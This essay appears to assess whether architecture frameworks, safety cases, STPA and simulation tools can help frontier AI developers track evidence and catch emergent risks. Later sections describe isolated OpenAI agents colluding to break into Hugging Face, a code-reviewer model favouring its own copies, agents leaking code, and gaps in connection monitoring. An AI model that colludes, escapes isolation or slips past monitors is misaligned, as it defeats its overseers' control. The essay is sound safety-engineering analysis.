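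Instead, the university had ten types of document and five processes. Staff called engagement managers visited each department with a roadmap of its current and planned systems, and asked what it needed and what nobody used any more. For each proposed project, an architect sketched a design in enough detail to estimate the cost. Once a year, a committee of senior executives chose which projects to fund, and architects then wrote detailed designs for the project teams to build from. The documents were mostly Word files and diagrams in Google Drive. Architects still wasted some time on sketches for projects that the committee never funded.

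One university is weak evidence, but Kotusev argues that the result is general. He had reviewed 1,075 publications on enterprise architecture and found no real example of TOGAF's recommendations being useful. In *The critical scrutiny of TOGAF*, an opinion article that draws on his studies of more than two dozen companies, he says he has never seen or heard of anyone who really followed the cycle. Architects typically produced 8 to 12 kinds of document. TOGAF's defenders reply that organisations are supposed to adapt it. Kotusev compares this to advising people to eat soup with a fork "or any other instrument", and objects that TOGAF's manual of about 700 pages doesn't explain how to adapt it.

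This is good evidence that organisations ignore most of TOGAF, but weaker evidence that they gain nothing from it. The university's architects had studied it, and that shared training may have helped them in ways that a comparison of documents wouldn't reveal. The finding also may not apply to UAF, which provides a modelling language instead of a procedure. Still, a frontier developer that budgeted for all of TOGAF would probably pay for training and then drop most of the framework.

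The university's choice of documents is a better example for an AI developer than its way of storing them. Each type of document had known users and helped them make a specific decision. But Word files in a shared folder don't track which safety claims depend on checkpoint A.

### Models that change every few weeks

The defence frameworks were developed around equipment that takes years to buy, and the university's committee met once a year to choose its projects. A frontier developer may train several new checkpoints between two such meetings. Kotusev lists obsolescence as one reason people barely use architecture documents, even in ordinary companies.

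How much this matters depends on how quickly staff can correct the description. If a change arrives every T days and each update takes L days, the description is accurate for a share 1 − L/T of the time, and never accurate if L is at least as long as T. A 20-day update is tolerable for equipment that changes once a year, because the description is accurate about 95 per cent of the time. With a new checkpoint every 14 days, the description would never be accurate. If the update took one day, it would be accurate 93 per cent of the time.

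Much of an architecture model doesn't need to change this fast. In the typed graph, the items and links change daily, but the permitted combinations of types can stay the same for months. Training software can add a checkpoint and its links within seconds without anyone redesigning the model. The list of types is more rigid. If engineers invent a new kind of safeguard, someone has to add a type for it, which could involve a committee in a company with a large architecture office. A developer should let its safety engineers add a type the same day and tidy up later. They should add types sparingly, though, since the Pentagon's managers complained about frequent changes to their architecture.

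The safety argument can also leave room for the model to improve. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch for a frontier model, the developer allows for a year of improvement from better prompting and software, and for some additional training. It has to write a new safety case only when the model exceeds these allowances. This would save a lot of work, though the allowance is a forecast and may be too small. It also works better for claims about what a model can't do than for claims about how it tends to behave, which a small amount of training could overturn.

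A general-purpose model also has many uses, so a developer would need many safety cases, each a lot of work, as an anonymous expert quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* points out. This is a reason for safety cases to share records, since ten of them about one checkpoint could all link to the same weapons test.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had taken nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

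*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, describes how the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft went wrong. The manufacturers wrote it without involving anyone at the fleet's home base, where very few people knew it existed. It was signed off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that later destroyed an aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in the bay where fuel could reach hot pipes.

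In a linked record, a query for hazards without safeguards might have listed many of the open risks in seconds, but the list might not have stopped the sign-off. A rule that blocked approval while any serious hazard was open would have been harder to ignore, though someone in a hurry could have marked the hazards as closed.

Linking operational reports to safety claims might have helped more. The fleet had a history of fuel leaks going back to the 1970s, and each leak was evidence against the claim that fuel would stay away from the pipes. When a monitor catches a model misbehaving, an AI developer likewise needs to link that incident to any safety claims it counts against.

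Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases. Some were long partly because consultants wanted to justify their invoices and give the report a "thud factor". They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process more than the substance. An earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard from a former railway inspector that auditors followed paper trails without checking what was actually happening. Trace links would let auditors follow those trails faster, but that is little help if they still don't compare the documents with actual practice.

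Tim Kelly, a safety case researcher at the University of York, warned of "shelf-ware", meaning finished safety cases that nobody opens again. In a list of common traps that Haddon-Cave recommends, Kelly also warns that complex, colourful diagrams make their authors and readers overconfident. Haddon-Cave has seen GSN diagrams yards long. Offshore safety cases now run to 400 to 800 pages, and very few of the workers they protect will ever read one, according to the Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation*. A developer that drew all 82 UAF views would add many diagrams to a file that people already struggle to read.

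Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable". His inquiry found that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. He recommended short "Risk Cases" that the armed forces would write themselves, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. The Ministry of Defence considered Risk Cases and rejected them, according to Feakins and colleagues. The advice about authorship still suits an AI developer, because the engineers who train its models are likely to know about weaknesses that its compliance department doesn't.

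### Arguing towards a conclusion

Haddon-Cave wanted the new name because people who write safety cases tend to assume that the system is safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised the same concern in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Someone asked to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may ignore the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown this bias to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to avoid.

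Leveson suggests that regulators should specify a process. In a 2014 post to a system safety mailing list, she argues that engineers who must follow a set process can't choose what the regulator sees, so they can't leave out bad results. This would remove one opportunity for bias, but somebody still has to decide which hazards to put through the process. The approach also requires a process that works, and nobody has one yet for many of the risks from frontier AI.

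Leveson's other objection is harder to answer. In a post the next day, she says that engineers lack the techniques to determine whether a safety goal has been met, and that review can't help when the analysis methods are inadequate. AI developers face this problem when they interpret a low score on a dangerous-capability test, and an architecture framework would not solve it.

Peter Wilkinson, who worked on Britain's offshore safety case regime, disputes part of Leveson's criticism in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He says she gave no source for her statement that offshore oil had much higher accident rates under safety cases, and that published North Sea data don't support it. He accepts the point about confirmation bias, and proposes countering it with a skilled, well-paid regulator who rigorously challenges each safety case. Probably no government yet has inspectors who could do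 this for a frontier training run.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks the incentives at AI companies would make the bias worse. In *Focus transparency on risk reports not safety cases*, he expects that a company unable to write a good safety case would very likely carry on anyway, so its staff would feel pressure to write a flattering one. He had argued earlier, in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), that if very powerful AI arrived within about four years, companies probably couldn't protect it from the most capable governments or rule out that it was secretly working against them.

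Greenblatt would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which set out the strongest evidence for and against danger. A report would cover incidents, broken commitments and interviews with employees, and independent experts would check the company's redactions. He also gives an argument against his proposal, which is that when evidence is scarce, "there is no compelling evidence of danger" sounds like permission to continue, while "the company can't show that this is safe" sounds like a reason to pause. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof belongs with the developer, but he doubts that a poor safety case would lead to strong action. He would allow a safety case inside the risk report, where others could criticise it.

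Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, so Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases done badly. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't change the incentives Greenblatt describes. A veto over training runs, as in OpenAI's September guidelines, is a better answer if the people who hold it are willing to use it.

The architecture model is useful whether the company publishes a risk report or a safety case, because both draw on the same tests, incidents and model versions. Risk reports can also be long; Anthropic's first was 104 pages, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

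### Do safety cases work?

Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill have done the most direct research on this question, in two studies for NASA. Their 2015 report, *Current Practices in Constructing and Evaluating Assurance Cases With Applications to Aviation*, describes twelve uses of assurance cases in a range of fields. Their 2017 report, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"*, identified seven claims about the benefits. According to these claims, assurance cases:

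- succeed where they are suitable
- are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone
- allocate responsibility better than earlier practice
- organise information more effectively
- cope with modern problems of certification
- offer an efficient route to certification
- provide a practical way to show due diligence

The claims about responsibility and information matter most here, because those are what a developer would use an architecture model for. None of the seven claims is directly about whether assurance cases reduce accidents, and the claim that they succeed "where suitable" is almost impossible to disprove.

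The evidence behind the claims is also weak. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) point out in *Safety Cases* that the 2017 results come entirely from interviews about people's own experience and from published literature, which contained little systematic testing. They call the overall evidence for safety cases poor, even though they work at York, where GSN was developed. They think the useful question is whether a safety case improves safety more than spending the same money on something else, such as strict technical standards for one industry. A fair trial would be expensive because it would mean doing the same safety work twice, and few managers would pay for that.

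Wilkinson cites a 2003 review of the British offshore regime by the consultancy Vectra. It found good support for the view that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and some companies had never before examined their operations so systematically. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but generally positive. Some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost, and there were one or two suggestions that the expense could make continued operation uneconomic. The review was about perceived benefits, so it has much the same weakness as the NASA work.

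### Dissent, automation and fewer views

In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) tries to deal with confirmation bias by changing how people write the argument. The person writing the safety case divides a claim into smaller claims, then looks for challenges before dividing them further. A *rebuttal* is evidence that a claim is false. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the claim is that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, a novice succeeding in a trial would be a rebuttal. If the testers spent only one afternoon trying to get useful advice from the model, that would be an undercutting challenge.

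OpenAI's dissent report comes after the safety case is finished, when a serious objection could delay a training run. Hawkins's method finds objections earlier, when they are easier to fix, and still includes an independent review afterwards. A developer could store each challenge as an item linked to the claim it disputes, and make the claim fail its check until someone has answered the challenge. If an important claim had no challenges, a reviewer should ask whether anyone had looked for any. Hawkins demonstrates the method on an insulin pump but doesn't test whether it reduces bias. He also believes that a better process matters more than new notations or tools, which is a reason not to expect too much from a framework.

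Automation helps keep a safety case up to date, but researchers may automate the wrong part. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins suggest that safety cases might work by making engineers think about their systems, a benefit that could disappear if software wrote the argument. Joshua Clymer also expects most of their value to come from clearer thinking, and says in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* that publishing them is more work than it's worth. Software should therefore record which model checkpoint a test used, and a person should explain why the test supports the claim.

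The cost also depends on how many views people have to maintain. Following the example of Kotusev's university, a developer could start from its decisions and keep only the UAF views that help with them:

- **Should this training run continue?** Projects Processes shows its data, graders and starting model.
- **Which old results still apply?** Resources Roadmap shows which checkpoint replaced which, and Measurements holds the scores.
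- **Can we accept the remaining risk?** Security Traceability links each risk to its safeguards and owner.
- **Who can answer for this, or stop it?** Actual Resources Structure shows who holds each post.
- **Which other models might have a fault?** Actual Resources Connectivity shows which models trained or graded others.

That makes six views out of 82. The developer could stop maintaining any of them that nobody had used in a decision for six months, unless it was there for emergencies. For example, the view that traces faults between models might go unused for a year and then be the only useful one in an emergency.

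### Three ways to do it

A developer could adopt a full framework, keep these six views, or use no framework. Without a framework, it would write its safety cases from templates like those of Lee and colleagues, and record the version of every model, test and safeguard.

| | Full framework | Six views | Templates and version records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up effort | High: specialist staff, training, software and many views | Moderate: agree on types and connect the training software | Low: choose templates and start recording versions |
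| Upkeep | High, including views that few people use | Moderate if software records most links | Low at first, then rising as staff trace owners and affected models by hand |
| Speed of change | Slow if a central office must approve changes | Fast for new checkpoints, slower for new types of item | Fast to edit, but slow to find everything a change affects |
| Value to an outside reviewer | Broad coverage, but hard to find what matters | High for questions the views cover | Good for following the argument, weaker for tracing people and other models |

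Upkeep probably matters more than set-up, so a developer that considers only set-up time could reach the wrong answer. Suppose the six views take C more hours to set up than templates, save h hours each time something changes, and need u extra hours of upkeep per change. They make up for the extra set-up time after C / (h − u) changes. In an invented example where C is 2,000, h is 12 and u is 2, that takes 200 changes, or about 40 weeks at one change per working day. If researchers had to enter the links by hand and u rose to 11, it would take 2,000 changes, or nearly eight years.

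The case against full frameworks rests mostly on evidence, including Kotusev's research and the Pentagon's experience, although none of it comes from an AI company. The case for six views rests partly on evidence and partly on reasoning. The companies Kotusev studied managed with about ten documents, and the submarine engineers succeeded by starting small, but no frontier developer has published a test of these particular views. For templates, there is evidence that version records can go wrong when people forget to declare an input, but the prediction that tracing by hand will become expensive rests on reasoning.

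The ratings for outside reviewers are also based on reasoning, since nobody appears to have given reviewers the same safety case in all three forms and compared what they found. There is some practical support for using a standard format, whichever option a developer chooses. Hazards Forum notes that standard assessment methods save a regulator from having to learn a new one for each company. A developer that heavily customised its six views would lose part of this advantage.

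A developer could also adopt the options in stages. It could start with templates and version records, which it needs anyway, and add a view once staff have repeatedly struggled to answer the same question without it. However, it should record from the start which models trained or graded others, because that history is hard to recover later.

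## Can an architecture model reveal behaviour nobody designed?

A developer can record which models trained others because its staff set up each training run. *Emergent behaviour* is harder to record because it belongs to a whole system and appears in no description of the parts. For example, traffic can come to a standstill even when every car works and every driver is sensible, and an engineer who studied a single car would find nothing to suggest this.

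Behaviour nobody designed is an old problem in "systems of systems", where separately run systems combine to do something none could do alone. *Looking back and forward* (2024), a review of software engineering for such systems, calls emergent behaviour "perhaps the least understood aspect" of them.

### Lines missing from the diagram

Architecture views record the parts that people intended and the connections they declared. Most views are also static. UAF has views for states and sequences, but they contain only those an architect thought to draw. Kilicay-Ergin and Dagli argue in *Executable Modeling for System of Systems Architecting* that static frameworks in general help people communicate an architecture but give them no means of analysing how the system behaves.

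Suppose a developer runs 1,200 AI agents and declares that they are all isolated from each other. The diagram has 1,200 boxes with no lines between them. But the number of pairs that could conceivably interact is

1,200 × 1,199 / 2 = 719,400,

and there are more than 287 million possible groups of three. No architect could consider them one by one. In July 2026, according to METR, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated and acted together to break into Hugging Face's systems, an incident that OpenAI, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, gives as a reason for stronger safety and security standards across the industry.

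A missing line between two agents in an architecture model may mean that somebody tested for a connection and found none, or that nobody looked. A developer should therefore record "these agents can't communicate" as a claim with its own evidence and an accountable owner.

An architecture model can reveal some unplanned connections before the system runs. For example, two flats in a block may have no door between them but share a ventilation duct. If the model links both flats to the duct, software can search for a path between them and warn that smoke might spread along it. The search will miss this path if nobody recorded the duct, and it can't predict what will travel along the paths it does find.

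### Running the architecture as a simulation

Because static diagrams don't show behaviour over time, defence engineers developed *executable architectures*, in which software simulates the activities, resources and rules behind the DoDAF views. The argument for simulation is that emergent structures can't be deduced by analysing components in isolation. *EB-DEVS* (2020) makes this point in presenting a method for simulating flocks of birds, epidemics and processes inside cells.

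Richards, Shah and colleagues at MIT tried this on the Hubble Space Telescope in *Managing Complexity with the Department of Defense Architecture Framework* (2007). They produced only seven of DoDAF's 27 work products. A full set for a small drone with 150 components had taken two person-years, and Hubble has 400,000 parts. Their simulation ran five processes in parallel: wear on parts, the telescope's health, its imaging, repair missions and the delivery of images to scientists. They used it to compare repairs by Space Shuttle crews with repairs by a robot.

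The simulation showed how separate facts could combine into a danger. Hubble's battery starts with a capacity of 540 ampere-hours and loses 5 a month. Below 40, the telescope can't keep its optics warm enough to prevent permanent damage, and the battery reaches that level after 100 months. Repair missions fly every 36 months. If the missions in months 36 and 72 both fail, the telescope is lost eight months before the next one, in month 108. Neither the battery's entry in the model nor the mission schedule would alarm anyone who read it alone. (Richards and colleagues also conclude that Hubble can't survive two failures in a row, but they put the loss at six years, which doesn't fit their own figures.)

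In 25 simulated campaigns of each kind, Hubble was available for science about 73 per cent of the time with the Shuttle and 56 per cent with the robot. This result is much less of a discovery, because the team had assumed that one in ten Shuttle missions and nearly four in ten robot missions would fail, and had not tested how much the result depended on those assumptions. The telescope's physical design also didn't affect whether a simulated repair succeeded, so the simulation couldn't have revealed a panel that the robot was unable to open.

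Richards and colleagues cite a 2005 Pentagon survey in which 70 per cent of DoDAF developers were not building executable architectures.

### Searching for unwanted combinations

The Naval Postgraduate School, a university run by the US Navy, has developed a more systematic tool called Monterey Phoenix. Users describe what each participant can do, and the software generates every possible combination up to a limit, called the scope, on how often events repeat. *Verification and Validation of Behavior Models using Lightweight Formal Methods* (Giammarco, 2017), by the leader of the work, lists five unexpected behaviours found this way. In one, a drone returning to base because it is low on fuel spots a new target and begins to follow it. In another, a first responder gives an unconscious patient a drug that a bystander has already given. In a third, from a thesis on generating DoDAF models,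 an order system keeps waiting after the customer has cancelled.

The participants in these examples do what their instructions allow, but their combined actions cause a problem. Once people can see the problem, a single new rule may fix it, such as requiring a drone that is low on fuel to ask its operator before it follows anything new.

In a later presentation, Giammarco (2018) describes a model that generated 224 scenarios when its systems could interact freely, and six after the modellers added rules about interaction. She advises people to begin with few rules and tighten them later. An AI developer that began a simulation with the rule "the agents can't communicate" would remove the scenarios it most needed to see.

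Giammarco (2022), in *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix*, argues that other tools are biased towards behaviour that people already know about and want. In her example, a version of a robotics competition search and rescue model with few constraints exposed three unexpected rule breaches in two scenarios, which the modellers then corrected. Monterey Phoenix doesn't seem to require much expertise. In a four-week pilot, 60 college students found a substantial number of unexpected behaviours, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Intuitive NPS-Developed Behavior Analysis Tool Now Accessible to the Public*.

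Most of this evidence comes from the school that develops Monterey Phoenix, and the published examples are small. *System Behavior Models* (Ruppel, 2016), a thesis that Giammarco supervised, compares the tool with Petri nets, an older way to model processes. Both methods found the same possible outcomes for a simple exchange between two components, but the Petri net took more work to build. Monterey Phoenix may therefore be easier to use but find nothing that older methods would miss.

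It would be difficult to apply the method to hundreds of AI agents. If 20 agents could each choose between only three actions, there would be 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion, even ignoring the order of events. Monterey Phoenix avoids such numbers by relying on the "small scope hypothesis" that most flaws in a model show up in small examples. That is plausible for a cancelled order, but behaviour that needs several hundred agents wouldn't appear in a simulation of five.

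The modeller also has to know what each participant can do. A drone's manual lists its possible actions, and a simulated bird follows rules that a programmer wrote, but nobody has such a list for a frontier model. A developer would probably learn more from watching the real agents interact in a closed test environment than from any simulation built from diagrams. But this would be an ordinary test, and its results would go out of date when the checkpoint changes.

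### Asking how a working part could cause harm

Leveson helped to develop System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis that Ahlbrecht and colleagues built into their SysML model. It relies on people asking set questions about interactions, including those in which every part does its job. It has four stages, and the electric lock on the street door of the block of flats can illustrate them:

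1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The owner wants to avoid deaths in a fire, and burglaries. One hazard is that residents can't get out while smoke is filling the stairs.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows who or what gives each command, and what information comes back. The alarm panel tells the lock to release. The caretaker can override the panel.
3. **Look for unsafe commands.** The analyst asks how each command could do harm if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too long or short. The panel may fail to release the lock, or release it when there is no fire and let a burglar in. It may release the lock too late, or so briefly that the door locks again while people are still on the stairs.
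4. **Explain how this could happen.** The panel may report an open door because it sent the command, although no sensor confirms that the door opened. Or the caretaker may have switched off the automatic release after a burglary.

The panel, the lock and the caretaker could each pass a separate inspection. The remedies, such as a sensor on the door, come from looking at all three together.

The connectivity and personnel views in a UAF architecture model could supply much of the second stage, but someone would still have to mark which links carry commands and which carry feedback.

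### STPA on a frontier AI safety case

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied all four stages to a published sketch of a safety case. In the sketch, an AI company uses an agent that it doesn't fully trust to run research experiments, and has to show that the agent won't leak the company's code. Mylius treated the whole company as the system, including its developers, security team, human reviewers and monitoring software. He started from a list of 18 hazards, followed one through the remaining stages, and chose four unsafe actions to explain in detail.

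The analysis identified causes that the sketch had not made explicit. Some were technical, such as a bug in a safeguard when nothing checks that it worked. Others were human, such as a reviewer who is open to persuasion, or a security team that sees a problem but lacks the authority to stop the work when research leaders object. The last resembles what happened to the two OpenAI employees whose security warnings didn't delay the tests. STPA makes somebody ask why a security team might not use a shutdown procedure, whereas an architecture model could look complete with just the team, the procedure and a link between them.

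STPA can also deal with connections that aren't on the diagram. Mylius includes unauthorised communication as a hazard, so nobody using his method has to draw the connection first. Somebody still has to think of the hazard, though. The four questions make analysts less likely to forget a command they have listed, but do much less to help them list the right hazards.

Mylius acknowledges that his study covers one threat in one setting, after release to staff, and uses no information from a real developer about its systems. The safety case sketch wasn't meant to be exhaustive, so it is unsurprising that a longer analysis added to it. Mylius also accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. His results are qualitative and include no estimate of how likely each scenario is, though with so little data on these risks, a number might be no more reliable than the judgement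 behind it.

The effort that STPA requires is also uncertain. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects behind at least four major incidents that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented. That is encouraging, but the pilot concerned the reliability of online services, and it is easier to recognise an important defect after it has caused an incident. Mylius recommends that an AI company have one or two people try STPA on one threat, compare the results with its existing list of hazards, and record the effort involved. Such a trial would be better evidence than his paper of whether STPA finds anything that the company's own experts would have missed.

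### Where modern aircraft fail

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), two specialists in critical systems, had already warned in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that AI companies were looking for risk in too small an area. One cause of failure, they say, is drawing the system boundary around the equipment or the algorithm and leaving out the people and organisations that deliver the service. For AI, they would include the way a company distributes updates, since a faulty update can do harm everywhere at once. Architecture frameworks are good at drawing this wider boundary, because a team that works through UAF's rows has to consider posts, services and projects as well as software.

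Bloomfield and Rushby also describe accidents in which nothing breaks. Small, normal variations build up, happen to coincide, and push a complex system into behaviour that nobody expected. They think studying the parts separately works much less well for these "emergent misbehaviours".

Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation suggests that trace links may not solve the problem. Aircraft engineers verify that a finished system meets its safety requirements, and they validate the requirements by checking that they cover all the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, and that investigators have attributed all the failures to requirements validation. In the fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, the design had not accounted for how likely and how dangerous a fault in a single sensor was.

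Trace links are most useful for verification, because they connect each requirement to the test that shows it has been met. A developer could link every requirement to a test and still have missed a crucial requirement. If AI fails in the same way as aviation, an architecture model will mostly strengthen verification, which was already the strongest step.

AI is probably worse off because both steps are hard. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the makers of a general-purpose model don't know where people will use it, which makes the requirements hard to write. Nobody understands in detail how the model works, which makes verification hard. OpenAI conceded part of this when it blamed emergent complexity for the gap in rigour between AI safety cases and those in aviation. An AI developer may have to redo its hazard analysis for the next version of a model, whereas an aircraft maker can reuse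 most of its analysis for the next version of an aircraft.

### Comparing the record with what happens

The best argument for keeping an architecture model despite all this is that monitoring software can compare the connections it observes with those recorded in the model. Any observed connection missing from the model is one that nobody declared, and the software can report it as soon as it appears, even if no architect could have predicted it.

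R contains no connections between the 1,200 isolated agents. A single observed connection between any two of them is enough to raise an alarm, so the developer doesn't have to work out which of the 719,400 pairs is dangerous. OpenAI already applies a simple version of this rule. It trains its models offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞. Staff can also order a research job to stop, and the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

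This resembles what Bloomfield and Rushby call a guard, a fairly simple device that monitors a complicated system from outside. Operators can keep a nuclear reactor within safe limits by measuring a few flows, temperatures and pressures, without a detailed picture of the core. Engineers can likewise check connections without a theory of how the AI model thinks. The checking software is ordinary code, so they can test it with methods they already trust.

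Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that the safety frameworks they had examined didn't mention guards. Developers tested a model and then adjusted that same model, which Bloomfield and Rushby compared to "the fox guarding the henhouse". OpenAI's containment and monitoring rules have since addressed some of that complaint.

The comparison works less well when the record is long or incomplete. Suppose staff begin using a model, and monitoring detects two million connections a day. If 0.1 per cent of them are legitimate but missing from the record, the software raises 2,000 false alarms daily, and engineers would soon stop reading them. A developer should therefore start with isolated training runs, where the list of permitted connections is short, and expect less from the method once the model can reach the company's messages and source code.

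Monitoring also has to see the connection. If each undeclared connection has probability p of being noticed, and there are n of them, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at 30 per cent and ten connections, the monitor has about a 97 per cent chance of noticing at least one. But the formula assumes that the chances of noticing each connection are independent. If all ten use one route that nobody watches, the chance is zero. *Looking back and forward* recommends placing probes on the individual systems, on the whole, and on the interactions between them. It also notes that a system which monitors itself typically has no information about its interactions with others. Separate monitors for each agent could therefore report all 1,200 agents as normal while the group behaved abnormally.

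### When every connection is permitted

Software that checks for undeclared connections can't detect problems that arise through declared ones. The drone that followed a new target used its own camera and controls, so a list of permitted connections would have contained nothing suspicious. Simulation is better at exposing this kind of problem, provided someone can describe what each participant might do.

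A changed disposition inside a single model is harder still to detect. Suppose a developer uses one model to review code that other agents write, and after further training the reviewer becomes more lenient towards code from copies of itself. It still receives code and sends approvals through the same connections. The system's structure hasn't changed, so R and O match exactly, even though its output has become less safe.

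If the developer recorded the new checkpoint, the check for superseded evidence would show that the old tests of the reviewer no longer apply. That wouldn't help if the disposition had already been there and appeared only when the reviewer met an unfamiliar kind of task. New tests might not establish whether the reviewer has the disposition either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure whether a more powerful model might work against the people in charge of it. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models only to do well on those tests.

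The developer would have to look at the reviewer's decisions. It could ask people to repeat a random sample of the reviews without knowing which agent wrote the code, and compare their verdicts with the reviewer's. If the comparison showed a bias, the architecture model would become useful again, because engineers could follow its links to every piece of code the reviewer had approved and every system now running it.
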